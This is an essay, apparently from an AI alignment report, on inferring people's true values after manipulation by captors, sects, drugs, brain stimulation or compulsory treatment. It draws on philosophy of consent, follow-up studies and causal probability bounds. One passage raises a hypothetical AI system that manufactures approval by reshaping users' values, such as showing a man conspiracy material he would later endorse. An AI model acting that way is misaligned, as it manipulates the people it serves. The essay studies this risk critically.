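| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| 60% | 95% | 39% | 89% |

The learner gets these results by multiplying its initial odds by the ratio of the two chances. With 80% and 30%, the ratio is about 2.7, so even odds become 2.7 to 1, a probability of about 73%. With 90% in both cases, the ratio is 1, so his endorsement leaves the odds unchanged, however sincere it is. In the last row, the ratio is below 1, so his endorsement lowers the odds. This could happen if the captors demanded unreserved praise, while people who reach such a creed by themselves tend to keep a few doubts.

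A starting probability of 50% is probably too high. If 5% of people like him would have adopted the creed without captivity, the 80% and 30% rates would raise the probability that he would have adopted it to just 12%.

The two rates will be close together if the captors taught approval as part of the creed, for instance by telling their captive that gratitude is a sign of sincerity. They will also be close if a person would suffer for saying no, as the man from the sect would if he stood to lose his family. They will be further apart if people who have been through the same treatment usually drop the creed once they are free, as Lifton's prisoners of war seem to have done. A man who still endorses his captors' creed ten years after his release would then be unusual. He may have his own reasons for holding it, though his captors may instead have been unusually thorough.

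The learner cannot work out these rates from the prisoner alone, and asking him repeatedly would not help much, because if his captors produced his first yes, they probably produced the later ones too. If the learner treated ten endorsements as independent evidence, at rates of 80% and 30%, it would overstate their combined weight and arrive at odds of about 18,000 to 1.

### Glad either way

People often make decisions by imagining how they will feel about them later. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked, so she worked. Harman thinks this is good reasoning, because working was the better choice and she would be glad of it for that reason.

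Gladness can also have other sources. Harman considers a 14-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and reasonably not wish it away. If she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be just as glad. So her future gladness can't show that having a baby now is the better choice. It also doesn't show that both choices are reasonable, since Harman thinks the girl's life would go much better if she waited.

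The strength of a person's later endorsement is no better a guide. In another of Harman's examples, a mother of four is barely coping, and a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. If she had the child anyway, she would be far gladder of it than she would have been of prudently stopping at four. A learner should therefore be careful about treating the prisoner's fervour as a sign that the creed suits him.

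Harman's explanation is that what people can reasonably prefer changes as their attachments and characters change. Beliefs always aim at the truth, so there is a case for trusting what a better-informed future self will believe. Preferences have no such fixed target. Harman lists circumstances in which future gladness stops being a good reason for a choice:

- The gladness would be unreasonable. Harman's example is a drug that makes people choose terribly and feel happy about it, which may be close to the patient's situation.
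- It would come from misleading evidence.
- It would come from love for a particular person.
- It would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

The last of these fits the prisoner, who now looks down on his former self. His gladness about the change may be reasonable given who he is now, without being evidence that the change was for the better.

Howard thinks expected approval can be more useful than this if we compare how the person would feel under each option. In one of her examples, an old circus clown blesses his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude. But breaking the boy's legs would also close off most other lives to him, and people often come to prefer what is still within reach, so the father could not have told real approval from a way of coping. If he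 had left the boy's legs alone, the boy would have been glad of that too, without this reason for doubt. Howard concludes that the boy's future attitudes can justify sparing his legs but not breaking them.

If the woman would later thank her doctors for treating her dependence, but would go on regretting it without treatment, her expected approval would be a reason to offer treatment. Harman finds no counterexample to the rule that people should do something if they would be glad to have done it and would regret not doing it, but leaves open whether someone could reasonably regret the right choice.

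We learn less from the comparison about the man from the sect, who might have been glad of either upbringing. A learner could suspect that he has simply adapted to a life with few options, but Howard warns against assuming this too quickly. She thinks the parents of a deaf baby can reasonably believe deaf adults who say they are glad to be deaf, partly because many of the hardships deaf people face come from how others treat them. A narrow life in a sect may also look worse from outside than it is. It would matter whether the elders had deliberately closed off other lives, as the clown's father did.

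### Consent after the fact

Premise 3 has serious defenders, mostly in the debate about paternalism, which Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* defines roughly as restricting people's liberty for their own good. Dworkin suggests that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see the wisdom of it, and calls this "future-oriented consent". Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1976) bases a general theory on actual consent, which people can give after the event.

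The theory concerns people who interfere for someone's own good. It might cover the man's parents, the patient's doctors and even the captors, if they believed they were saving the prisoner. It does not cover whoever sold opioids to a girl of 13, whatever she thinks of it now.

The philosopher Donald VanDeVeer found it mysterious that consenting today could waive a right someone had yesterday. Chwang replies that consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or be compensated, and that people can do this after the act. A graduate student once cited an unpublished draft of Chwang's article and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had not wanted the citation but told the student he didn't mind it.

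VanDeVeer also objected that the person might be struck by lightning before consenting, which would leave the rightness of an act to chance. Chwang answers that chance can also interfere with consent given beforehand, as when someone deceives a surgeon into thinking a patient has agreed. If we judge the surgeon by what she could reasonably expect, we should judge people who rely on later consent the same way.

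Chwang answers most objections by arguing that they apply equally to consent given in advance. For example, Peter Gardner worried that nostalgia makes people approve of what they once suffered, and Chwang replies that wishful thinking can also make people agree to things in advance. This reply is fair for consent in general, but it is less convincing for the prisoner, whose captors may have reshaped his memories.

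A harder objection is that a man may not force sex on a woman even if he expects her to approve later. Chwang says that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal at the time outweighs consent given at another time. A woman who agreed yesterday can still refuse today, so the problem also arises with earlier consent. But remaking someone's deepest values also seems intimate enough to need such a rule. If so, the prisoner's resistance in his cell would outweigh his present approval.

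The prisoner can still decide not to press charges, and other people should normally respect that decision, but it would not show that his captors were entitled to do what they did. An interference can also be justified without later approval. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers someone who is stopped from walking onto a bridge they don't know is unsafe. If the walker then condemns the interference, it would be wrong to interfere again, but the original act was still justified, provided the rescuer did not know that the walker would object.

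### Approval that the influence produced

The best-known argument against relying on later approval is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. He imagines two people in full possession of their reason who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. Some psychological process could convert each to the other's view against their will, and both would later accept their new beliefs conscientiously. Rawls says we still may not do this to them.

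Later approval is not enough to justify converting someone. If it were, it would also justify converting them back, since they would approve of that too. Rawls requires that people could come to accept what others decide for them, but he does not think this is enough. The person's reason must also have evidently failed, and justice and the person's own settled aims must guide the decision where those aims are known. Evers, in *Rawls and Children*, goes a little too far in reading Rawls as ruling out future-oriented consent altogether because someone could brainwash a child into accepting anything.

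Chwang poses the problem with a mad scientist who brainwashes people into consenting to what he has done to them. Chwang treats this as another case of people changing their minds, and gives their opinion before the brainwashing more weight than their opinion after it. This reasoning applies to the prisoner even without a record of his earlier values, because his captors had to hold him by force, so he presumably objected to what they were doing. His objection counts against the captors, but a learner cannot infer from it what his earlier values were.

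Chwang admits that the reply fails for children raised in a cult. They grew into their beliefs and "never had the chance to dissent", and the same is true of children with a perfectly good education. In the case of the man from the sect, even a perfect record of his childhood would contain no earlier opinion for a learner to prefer.

For such cases, Chwang looks at how the approval came about. Brainwashing produces consent by skipping the person's reasoning, whereas a walker pulled back from a dangerous bridge can still think about whether to be grateful. But Chwang leaves open which causes of approval are acceptable, and the distinction is as hard to apply to infants as Mele's idea of bypassing is.

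Williams states a similar principle about political power: people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that power produced the acceptance. The captors cannot cite the prisoner's gratitude as proof that they treated him well, because they produced that gratitude. Williams thinks the principle is sound but that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle conflicts with Williams's wider aim of drawing political norms from political life itself. That is a problem for Williams's theory as a whole, but it does not support the captors' claim.

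One way to apply the principle is to ask what people would accept if nobody could force them. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes this as Williams's own test of whether a ruler is legitimate. The result depends on how much force we imagine removing. If the elders merely lost all power to punish people who leave, the man might stay, and his acceptance would then pass the test. If we also removed his whole upbringing, he would probably never have heard of the elders, and his acceptance would fail. But almost any adult's acceptance of their community would fail this stricter version.

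### Everyone's approval has causes

The strongest defence of the man's endorsement is that every adult approves of their values for reasons that go back to things they did not choose. Howard argues against Rawls that our circumstances, relationships and bodies all help to cause our values, and that parents shape their children's interests without asking. Williams similarly argues that historical conditions produced our political convictions, but that this gives us no reason to end up with none, or with someone else's. If having outside causes disqualified the man's faith, it would equally disqualify the atheism he might have learned in another family.

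A better reason to distrust approval is that the process that changed the person would have produced it whatever they had come to believe. Rawls's imaginary process is like this, because it can turn either believer into the other and leave both content. Forced piano lessons are different, because some children who go through them grow up hating the piano. A grateful adult pianist could have ended up the same way, so the gratitude is some evidence that the lessons suited them.

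Howard looks at the reasons people can give for their approval. If a patient can say only that she is glad because the treatment made her glad, her gladness justifies nothing. If she has since developed values that she can defend in their own right, her gladness may provide some justification. A learner could therefore ask the man why he values his faith and see whether his reasons go beyond what the elders taught him to say.

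However, a child of devout parents may well grow up devout and grateful for it, and could have been just as devout and grateful in a family of another religion. Such a person's approval, unlike approval of piano lessons, is also weak evidence of what they would have valued elsewhere. Premise 2 therefore fails for many people whom nobody would call manipulated. This rarely matters, because a learner normally serves the values people have without estimating what another childhood would have given them. Making that estimate only for people from sects needs a justification, such as evidence that the man could not question his teachers or leave.

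### The cost of ignoring what people say

A learner that dismissed the man's endorsement of his faith entirely would leave him no way to speak for himself. It would attribute any praise to the sect's influence and treat any criticism as a sign of recovery. The table above shows that this is inconsistent. If declining to endorse the faith would lower the probability that he would have chosen it anyway, endorsing it must raise that probability at least a little.

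There is also a moral objection. Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in John Stuart Mill's work. The first is that people usually know their own interests best, which may be untrue of someone after years of manipulation. The second is that coercing people for their own good denies that they are independent agents, and that being able to choose is good whether or not the choice is wise. This second argument would apply to the man even if the sect had impaired his judgment, because it does not depend on how well he judges his interests.

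Rescuers cannot rely on later approval any more than captors can. If an assistant gradually talked the prisoner out of his creed, he might thank it sincerely, just as he now thanks his captors. *Weak Paternalism* warns of "manufactured consent" when nobody can find out what a person really prefers, because helpers may shape the person's values to match their own and then win the person's approval for it. An AI system that treated predicted approval as permission could do the same to almost anyone. It could show Bob the conspiracy material, for example, because he would approve of it once he had seen it.

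Doubts about premises 2 and 3 do not undermine premise 1, which is enough for many decisions, such as what to order for the prisoner's lunch. An assistant has more reason to hesitate over sending his savings to his former captors, because he could not easily undo the transfer and they may have made him want it.

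## What people say once the influence is lifted

Before sending the prisoner's savings to his former captors, an assistant would want to know whether he is likely to regret it in a few years. Researchers have asked similar questions of people who came out of Chinese prisons, left sects, stopped a drug or recovered after compulsory psychiatric treatment. Many had changed their minds, and their later views depended partly on how they got out.

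### Western prisoners in China

The closest real parallel to the prisoner is "thought reform", which the Chinese authorities imposed on some Western missionaries, professionals and businesspeople in the early 1950s. *Brainwashing* (Schein, 1960) describes how hunger, lack of sleep and chains wore the prisoners down, while cellmates denounced them around the clock until they confessed. Once prisoners saw that their cellmates sincerely believed in reform, some began to judge their own past from "the people's standpoint". The authorities wanted confessions based on real events, not invented crimes. For example, someone who had written home about a trip through farming country had to recognise that the letter could have given an enemy economic information.

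A prisoner who accepted this still remembered the letter correctly. He had changed his standard for judging it, so he could change his mind again after his release without learning new facts.

Schein estimates that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full process, and says that few prisoners still defended Communism and repeated their confessions once they were free. Of the Americans who did, several eventually wondered how they could ever have believed what they had said, several wavered between the two sides, and several went on believing that they were guilty and that the Communists had treated them leniently. Some were grateful for the chance to reform themselves. Schein found virtually no ideological conversion among the several thousand United Nations soldiers who met a milder version of the programme in Korea, although some had collaborated to survive.

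Lifton interviewed 25 Western civilians, most of them in Hong Kong soon after their release, and got news of 21 of them about three or four years later. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he reports that their inner struggle was most intense in the first weeks and months and had usually eased a great deal after a year. By then they had worked out explanations of what had happened to them, and some of these were clearly wrong. A bishop remembered always outwitting his captors, which Lifton knew to be untrue. A priest whom Lifton calls Father Simon still defended his conversion to Communism. He denied that his captors had been brutal, and had reinterpreted his whole life to fit his new beliefs.

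The bishop's account of what he had thought before or during his imprisonment would be no more reliable than Father Simon's. If the prisoner later rejected his creed and described the man he used to be, a learner could not assume that the description matched his values before the manipulation.

Father Vechten, a Dutch missionary, returned to his old values more fully than Father Simon did. He stopped in Rome on his way home and wept in St Peter's, and he told Lifton that his way of thinking then "became more that which I had formerly". For a long time he could not forgive himself for cooperating in prison, because nobody had tortured him. He considered it a turning point when a senior churchman assured him that priests who had been tortured had been in no harder position than he had. Prison still left him quicker to find fault with himself and others. When a colleague blamed his bat for a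 bad shot at table tennis, Vechten joked that a Chinese prison would teach him what was really his own fault. He also hated Communism more than he had before his arrest.

Vechten thought he would have been "a broken man" if the Church had received him coldly. Schein also held that new attitudes lasted only if they fitted a person's other values and people back home supported them. The prisoner in the invented case has lost his old friends and has no Church to return to. His creed might last longer than Vechten's cooperation did simply because nobody around him offers an alternative.

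Both studies have serious weaknesses. The samples are small, the researchers relied on their own judgment of who had changed, and they had no interviews from before the arrests. Some Westerners were also still in Chinese prisons when Schein wrote.

### People who leave sects

The sociologist Eileen Barker spent nearly seven years studying members of the Unification Church, often called Moonies. Many people attended a recruitment meeting and never joined, and many who joined later left of their own accord. Barker concluded that brainwashing could not explain this pattern. Another sociologist, James Richardson, added that new religious movements should have grown quickly if they had such powerful techniques, and most have not. These are good arguments against the idea that recruits cannot resist. They are less informative about the members who stayed, and even less so about someone like the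 man from the sect, whom nobody recruited.

Former sect members disagree about whether they were brainwashed. Trudy Solomon (1981) and James Lewis (1986) found that those who had been deprogrammed, or had contact with organised opponents of sects after leaving, were more likely to say they had been brainwashed, while those who had left of their own accord were less likely to. In deprogramming, relatives hire someone to hold a member, often by force, and argue until the member renounces the group.

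This has two possible explanations. Deprogrammers may teach people to describe their past as brainwashing, which would make the new account partly the product of a second influence. Or families may turn to deprogramming only when a member is deeply involved and shows no sign of leaving, in which case deprogrammed people really were under stronger influence. Both are probably true to some extent, and it is hard to separate them with a survey of former members.

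A survey's result can also depend heavily on who takes part. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of deprogrammed people and 10% of those who walked out say they were brainwashed. If half of a sample recruited through a support group have been deprogrammed, 45% of the sample will report brainwashing. If only a tenth of all leavers have been deprogrammed, the figure for all leavers is 17%.

There is some evidence that people who leave in different ways already differed before they left. *Grieving the Living*, a study of former Jehovah's Witnesses, compares people whom the organisation expelled with people who chose to go. Those it expelled seemed to have felt more strongly connected to it beforehand, and one called it "my tribe". However, they described this attachment after losing their community, and the memory experiments discussed earlier are a reason to treat such accounts with caution.

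Experts, too, disagree about why people join sects. According to Psychiatric Times, most sociologists and scholars of religion think people join because of what they believe about the group, while many mental health professionals attribute it to thought reform. This may be partly because sociologists who visit a group meet contented members, while therapists are more likely to meet people who left in distress. A learner that relied only on therapists' case notes would probably overestimate how many members would come to condemn their group.

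*Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (2026) describes the view of some clinicians that members have a "pseudo-identity" that the group has built over their "true Self". It also notes that members may seem well adjusted inside the group but develop anxiety, depression or symptoms of trauma after leaving. The idea of a true self makes some sense for a person who had friends, opinions and plans before joining at 25, but much less for the man from the sect.

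People who grew up inside such groups often say the group both harmed and helped them. *Being in-between* (2023) reports interviews with former members, one of whom said that the group had "destroyed a lot" for them and their siblings. The same person said they still benefited from having learned there to talk to strangers and stand up for their beliefs, even though those beliefs had been almost forced on them since early childhood.

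Leaving a group is also different from giving up its beliefs. *Grieving the Living* distinguishes former Witnesses who still hold the faith from those who have abandoned it. Someone may leave because of a quarrel, a marriage or an expulsion and still believe everything they learned as a child. If the man left his sect tomorrow, a learner would still have to ask him what he believed. It might be wise to ask again after a year or two, because he would have lost his family and everyone he knew, and his first answers might come more from grief than from reflection.

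### Drugs and devices that doctors can stop

When a drug may have caused a patient's gambling, a doctor may be able to stop the drug and see what changes. *Pathological gambling in a patient on piribedil*, by Lu, Xun and Wang, describes a patient who began gambling while taking piribedil, a drug that imitates dopamine. It also cites a follow-up study of Parkinson's patients whose compulsive behaviour eased to varying degrees after they reduced or stopped such drugs. When the patient in the paper stopped piribedil, tremor and unsteady walking came back, and the doctors had to control these symptoms with other medicines.

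If the invented patient's gambling faded within weeks of stopping the drug, that would be strong evidence that the drug had been sustaining it. The patient could then say what they thought of their years of gambling, without the urge to gamble affecting the answer.

The drug may, however, have strengthened an urge the patient already had. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* reports pathological gambling in 1.7 to 6.1% of people with Parkinson's disease, compared with 0.9 to 2.5% of the general public. Among people with Parkinson's, it is more common in those who are impulsive, seek novelty or have a personal or family history of drug or alcohol abuse. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, found estimates ranging from 2.6 to 34.8% for impulse control disorders as a whole in Parkinson's patients. Most patients on these drugs don't start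 gambling, so a learner should consider whether this patient had always enjoyed risk but controlled the urge until treatment began.

Deep brain stimulation can be quicker to reverse. Surgeons implant electrodes that pass a current into the brain, usually to treat Parkinson's disease, and doctors can turn the current down or off. Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old man who became manic three years after the operation. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his insight and judgment returned, but his physical symptoms became much worse. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that the doctors had less and less room to adjust the stimulation as his disease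 progressed.

*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a patient whose doctors discussed his options with him while his stimulator was off. He asked them to turn it back on, although this meant losing his competence again and spending his life in a psychiatric hospital.

A learner that expected people to reject an influence once they were free of it would have got this man wrong. He wanted relief from his physical symptoms and accepted the loss of his judgment to get it. His choice does not show that he approved of the manic spending or thought his grandiose plans were really his own. On a clear day, the woman who depends on opioids might similarly ask to keep taking one because she dreads withdrawal, while thinking that her cravings have nothing to do with what she cares about.

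It is also doubtful that he was free of influence when he chose, because severe physical symptoms can put pressure on anyone's decision, and his doctors had no neutral third condition in which to ask him. But he had experienced both conditions and understood the drawbacks of each, so he was better informed than most patients are when they consent to treatment.

Based on cases like this, Meier and D'Sa propose a general procedure of asking patients about important treatments twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. They imagine Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, she feels low and refuses a difficult operation that might prolong her life, but with it off, she feels able to face the operation. She passes the legal test of her ability to decide in both conditions, so a doctor who relied only on that test would not notice the difference.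 If a patient gives the same answer both times, Meier and D'Sa consider the preference unaffected by the stimulation. They suggest five strategies for when the answers differ.

This is close to the comparison the learner in the feast example wanted to make, because the same person answers with and without the influence. However, switching off the stimulator removes only the effects of the current itself. Meier and D'Sa acknowledge that these can take up to a few hours to wear off, that scarring from the electrodes is probably permanent and that stimulation may cause minor long-term changes in the brain. The person's life may also have changed. If Ruth had lost her friends through years of low mood, she might refuse the operation in both conditions because she had nobody to look after her. Her two answers would match, but the stimulator would still have influenced both.

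Many drugs are harder to test this way because they stay in the body for days or weeks. Stopping can also cause withdrawal, which would affect the second answer. This would be a serious problem for the woman. Nobody can temporarily remove the influence of a creed or an upbringing.

### Patients treated against their will

The largest studies of changed judgments are of people admitted to psychiatric hospitals without their consent. The illness can be seen as the influence on the patient's wishes, and treatment may lift it. One common defence of compulsory treatment is that patients will be grateful once they are well, which the psychiatrist Alan Stone called the "thank you" theory. Later approval raises the questions about consent discussed in the previous section, but it is still useful to know how often patients approve.

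Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 patients in Pennsylvania and Virginia within two days of admission, and tried to find them again about a month after they went home. Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London first checked which patients had regained the mental capacity to decide about treatment, then asked those patients for their views. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, a study in ten European countries, questioned involuntary patients after three months, and an English study across 22 hospitals did so after a year.

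| Study | People who answered | When | Share who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 who had said at admission that they did not need hospital | About a month after discharge | 52% |
| London | 35 who had lacked capacity and regained it | At discharge or after one month | 83% |
| London | 49 who had lacked capacity and not regained it | At discharge or after one month | 41% |
| Ten European countries | 1,353 involuntary patients | After three months | 63% |
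| England | 396 involuntary patients | After one year | 40% |

Differences in the questions account for some of the spread. The American patients said whether they had needed to be in hospital, and the London patients said whether doctors had made the right decisions for them. The English patients rated how right the admission had been from 0 to 10, and any score above 5 counted as approval.

The London figures are the most relevant to the learner because they separate patients who had recovered their judgment from those who had not. Patients who regained capacity were much more likely to approve of their treatment. But the sample is small, and the true approval rate among them could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 93%. The comparison may also be partly circular, because the capacity test includes whether patients appreciate how the information about their illness applies to them. Patients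 who come to agree with their doctors about being ill are more likely to pass, and also more likely to think the doctors were right to treat them.

Gardner and colleagues found that patients looking back on their admission felt just as coerced as before and thought the process no fairer, so there was little sign of gratitude, even among those who now believed that they had needed to be there. This is evidence against the objection that the hospital was the real influence and that patients had simply learned to approve of it. If treatment had made them more positive or compliant in general, they should have looked back more kindly on everything about the admission. Some patients may still have been in two minds all along and denied needing help only because other people were pressing them to accept it.

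Most patients who changed their minds came to believe they had needed hospital. Only nine of the 198 American patients who had said at admission that they needed it later said they had not. But the 52% in the table includes people who had entered voluntarily despite thinking they did not need to. Among those who had denied needing hospital and were committed, 61% still denied it afterwards. Of the patients who had felt coerced, 44% changed their minds, compared with 72% of those who had not.

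How staff treated patients seemed to matter in Europe as well. Among patients given medication by force, 57.7% later approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for several other factors. Forced medication may have caused some of the disapproval, but staff may also have used it more on patients who objected most strongly and would have kept objecting anyway.

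Legal status is a poor guide to what people originally wanted. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* found that nearly a third of involuntary patients in Norway wanted to be in hospital when researchers asked them after admission. If these patients approved later, that would not be a change of mind. The English figure of 40% after a year may therefore include many people who never really objected. Only a study that asks the same people twice can show how many changed their minds.

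Patients interviewed by Katsakou and colleagues gave different reasons for their views of their admission. Those who thought it was right said they could not have recognised their need for help while acutely ill. Those who thought it was wrong believed something less coercive would have been enough, and felt the admission had permanently threatened their independence. A third group believed they had needed treatment but that it could have been gentler. A learner that recorded only "approves" or "disapproves" would miss this third view, which may be the most useful for deciding what to do next time.

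Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia as they left hospital. None thought the admission had been wholly necessary or an act of care. They said they had been angry, stressed or perfectly well, and not psychotic. Nine people are too few to show how common such views are. The patients may also still have been partly ill, since people can be well enough to go home and still lack insight into what happened. But a learner that attributed every such complaint to remaining illness would never conclude that a hospital had made a mistake.

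The findings for anorexia resemble those in general psychiatry. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026) found that long-term patients felt mostly negative about inpatient care, yet many later accepted that it had been necessary, especially for restoring their weight. A review from the same year, *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, reports that many young people are later grateful for treatment they resisted, particularly if they get on well with their carers and the staff. As with former sect members, their view of the past seems to depend partly on who is around them when they look back.

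### People who never answer

About 104 of the patients Gardner and colleagues studied had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, and 64 of these answered the question again a month after discharge. Of those 64, 33 had changed their minds. The share of all 104 who changed their minds would be 32% if none of the other 40 did, and 70% if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, because the patients the researchers could not find were similar to the others in age, diagnosis, legal status and initial opinion.

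The English study's results are much less certain. Of 1,570 eligible patients, 396 gave an opinion a year later, and about 158 of them approved. Depending on what the other 1,174 thought, the share of all eligible patients who approved could be anywhere from 10% to 85%.

People are often missing from these studies for reasons connected with the answers they would have given. A patient who hated the hospital may refuse to speak to anyone who seems to belong to it. A study of former sect members cannot include people who stayed, and some of them may have stayed because the life suits them. Lifton's interviews in Hong Kong could not include prisoners who had died or had chosen to remain with their captors.

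The most obvious people to ask about the woman's case are those who used opioids for decades and then recovered. They can describe craving from experience and say whether they now think it expressed anything they cared about. But this group leaves out people who died of overdoses and probably those who relapsed. People with a job, a home or a sister to return to probably recovered more often, so the accounts of those who recovered may make the drug seem easier to give up than it would be for her. Many will also have recovered in groups such as Narcotics Anonymous, which teach members to see addiction as a disease. Like Solomon's and Lewis's former sect members, they may have learned to tell their story in a particular way from the people who helped them leave.

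### Judgments that hold across different ways out

Since so many people change their minds once an influence ends, the prisoner's present approval is weak evidence of what he would think without it. But a learner can't just use the opinion the prisoner would have after leaving his creed, because that opinion would depend on whether he returned to a church, saw a deprogrammer or lived alone.

The learner can do better by comparing people who left the sect in different ways. Suppose people who quit the man's sect, people it expelled and people whose families had them deprogrammed all regretted giving it their savings, but only the deprogrammed rejected its prayers. The regret would be hard to attribute to any one way of leaving, so the learner would have some reason to expect that the man might come to share it. The deprogrammers could easily have caused the rejection of the prayers.

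Even the shared regret would come only from people who had left. Some members who gave their savings and stayed may be glad they did, so the learner would need to ask them too, even though they would still be under the influence it was trying to account for.

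## Inferring lost values from comparable people

Because the sect influenced everyone who left it as well as everyone who stayed, a learner could look for people who resemble the man but never came under its influence, and use their values as a guide to what he would have valued. For example, his parents' neighbours may have turned the sect's recruiters away and raised sons, now about his age, who formed their own opinions about faith and money. For the woman, the learner might look for girls from her school who never tried opioids; for the patient, people with the same illness who took a different drug; and for the prisoner, colleagues who left the country a month before his arrest.

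AI researchers have proposed something similar for recommender systems, which choose what people see on websites and apps. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes a result by Everitt and colleagues that a recommender has no incentive to manipulate a user's actual preferences if it serves the preferences the user would have had without ever using it.

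In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train two models on the histories of many users, so that data from other people fills gaps in one person's record. One model uses a user's later choices to infer what the user probably preferred at the start. The other predicts how those initial preferences would have developed under a different recommender. They tested the models only on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They also had to assume how users choose, because behaviour alone cannot identify preferences, and they warn that the estimates can be less accurate when the alternative recommender is very unlike those in the data.

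### Two outcomes for one person

Statisticians describe such questions in terms of potential outcomes, which are the results a person would have under each condition, including conditions that never occurred. Let V(1) be what the man values after growing up in the sect, and V(0) what he would have valued without it. V(0) represents his counterfactual values. The learner can observe V(1), at least roughly, but it can never observe V(0), because nobody grows up twice. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, explain that researchers therefore estimate outcomes for groups, and let people who escaped an influence stand in for what the others would have been like. This works under four conditions:

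- The groups are alike apart from the influence. If the neighbours' sons had grown up in the sect, they would on average have turned out like its members.
- Someone like the person did escape. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* gives the example of churchgoing. Among people with similar histories, some must attend and some must not, or the estimate goes beyond the data.
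- The influence did not reach the people who escaped indirectly, for instance through friends or relatives in the sect.
- The influence and its absence are each reasonably well defined. "Without the sect" could mean that his parents never joined, or that another family adopted him, and he might have valued different things in each case.

Researchers can check directly whether their data include similar people who escaped the manipulation, but they usually have to argue for the other conditions from what they know about how people came to be manipulated.

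### From a group to one person

Suppose the conditions hold, and 70% of people who grew up in the sect believe that they should give their savings to their church, compared with 20% of comparable outsiders. The man holds this belief. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows how to put limits on the probability of necessity, which here is the chance that he would have lacked the belief if he had not grown up in the sect.

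Out of 100 people from the sect, 70 hold the belief. Since the groups are comparable, 20 of the 100 would have held it without the sect and 80 would have lacked it. At most 30 of those 80 are among the members who lack the belief now, so at least 50 of the 70 believers, and possibly all 70, would have lacked it without the sect. The chance that any one believer would have lacked it is therefore between 71% (50/70) and 100%.

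If 50% of comparable outsiders hold the belief, only 50 of the 100 members would have lacked it without the sect. The members who lack it now can again account for at most 30 of those 50, so between 20 and 50 of the 70 believers would have lacked it. The chance that a given believer is one of them is therefore between 29% and 71%. The table shows the extreme cases behind these limits.

| Out of 100 members | 20% of outsiders believe: lower limit | 20% of outsiders believe: upper limit | 50% of outsiders believe: lower limit | 50% of outsiders believe: upper limit |
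|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would believe with or without the sect | 20 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Believe only because of the sect | 50 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Would believe only without the sect | 0 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Would never believe | 30 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Chance that a believer would have lacked the belief | 71% | 100% | 29% | 71% |

In general, if a is the share of influenced people who hold a belief and b is the share of comparable people who hold it, the lower limit is (a − b)/a, or zero if b is larger than a. The upper limit is the smaller of 1 and (1 − b)/a.

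If the sect never keeps anyone from a belief they would otherwise hold, the answer is exactly the lower limit. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) calls a similar assumption plausible for persuasive messages. The assumption is less safe for a strict upbringing, which may put some children off a belief they would have reached in a milder home. Such rebels make it more likely that the man's belief came from the sect, because if some members who lack the belief would have held it elsewhere, more of those who hold it must be people who would otherwise have lacked it.

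Courts have often held someone responsible for a harm when exposure more than doubled the risk. Tian and Pearl show that if the groups are comparable and exposure more than doubles the risk, the chance that the harm would not have happened without exposure is above one half. The test can miss cases, though, because this chance can also be above one half when the risk less than doubles. When 50% of outsiders hold the belief, the sect raises its frequency only 1.4 times, yet the chance that the man would have lacked it without the sect could be as high as 71%.

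All of this depends on the groups being comparable. Without that assumption, survey figures alone leave the chance anywhere from 0 to 100%, even if the influence never removes a belief. Weaker assumptions can still narrow that range. In *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, Jun and Lee (2025) studied televised election debates without assuming that viewers and non-viewers were alike. They assumed only the direction of certain effects and differences, and found that the debates could have persuaded at most a modest share of voters.

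A learner could apply similar reasoning to people who joined the sect as adults. If they were already at least as inclined to the belief as outsiders, and the sect never removes it, between 20 and 70 of every 100 recruits would have held it without joining. The chance that a believing recruit would otherwise have lacked it is therefore at most 71%, which was the lower limit for comparable groups. The man did not choose to join, but his parents may have, and he may have inherited some of what drew them to the sect.

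Sometimes a person's own choice narrows the range. Tian and Pearl imagine Mr A, who died after choosing to take a painkiller. In a randomized experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. From the experiment alone, the chance that the drug killed Mr A seems to be 12.5%. But another 2,000 patients chose for themselves. Of the 1,000 who took the drug, 2 died, and of the 1,000 who avoided it, 28 died. At the experiment's rate of 14 per 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died without the drug. All 28 were among those who avoided it, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug must therefore have killed Mr A.

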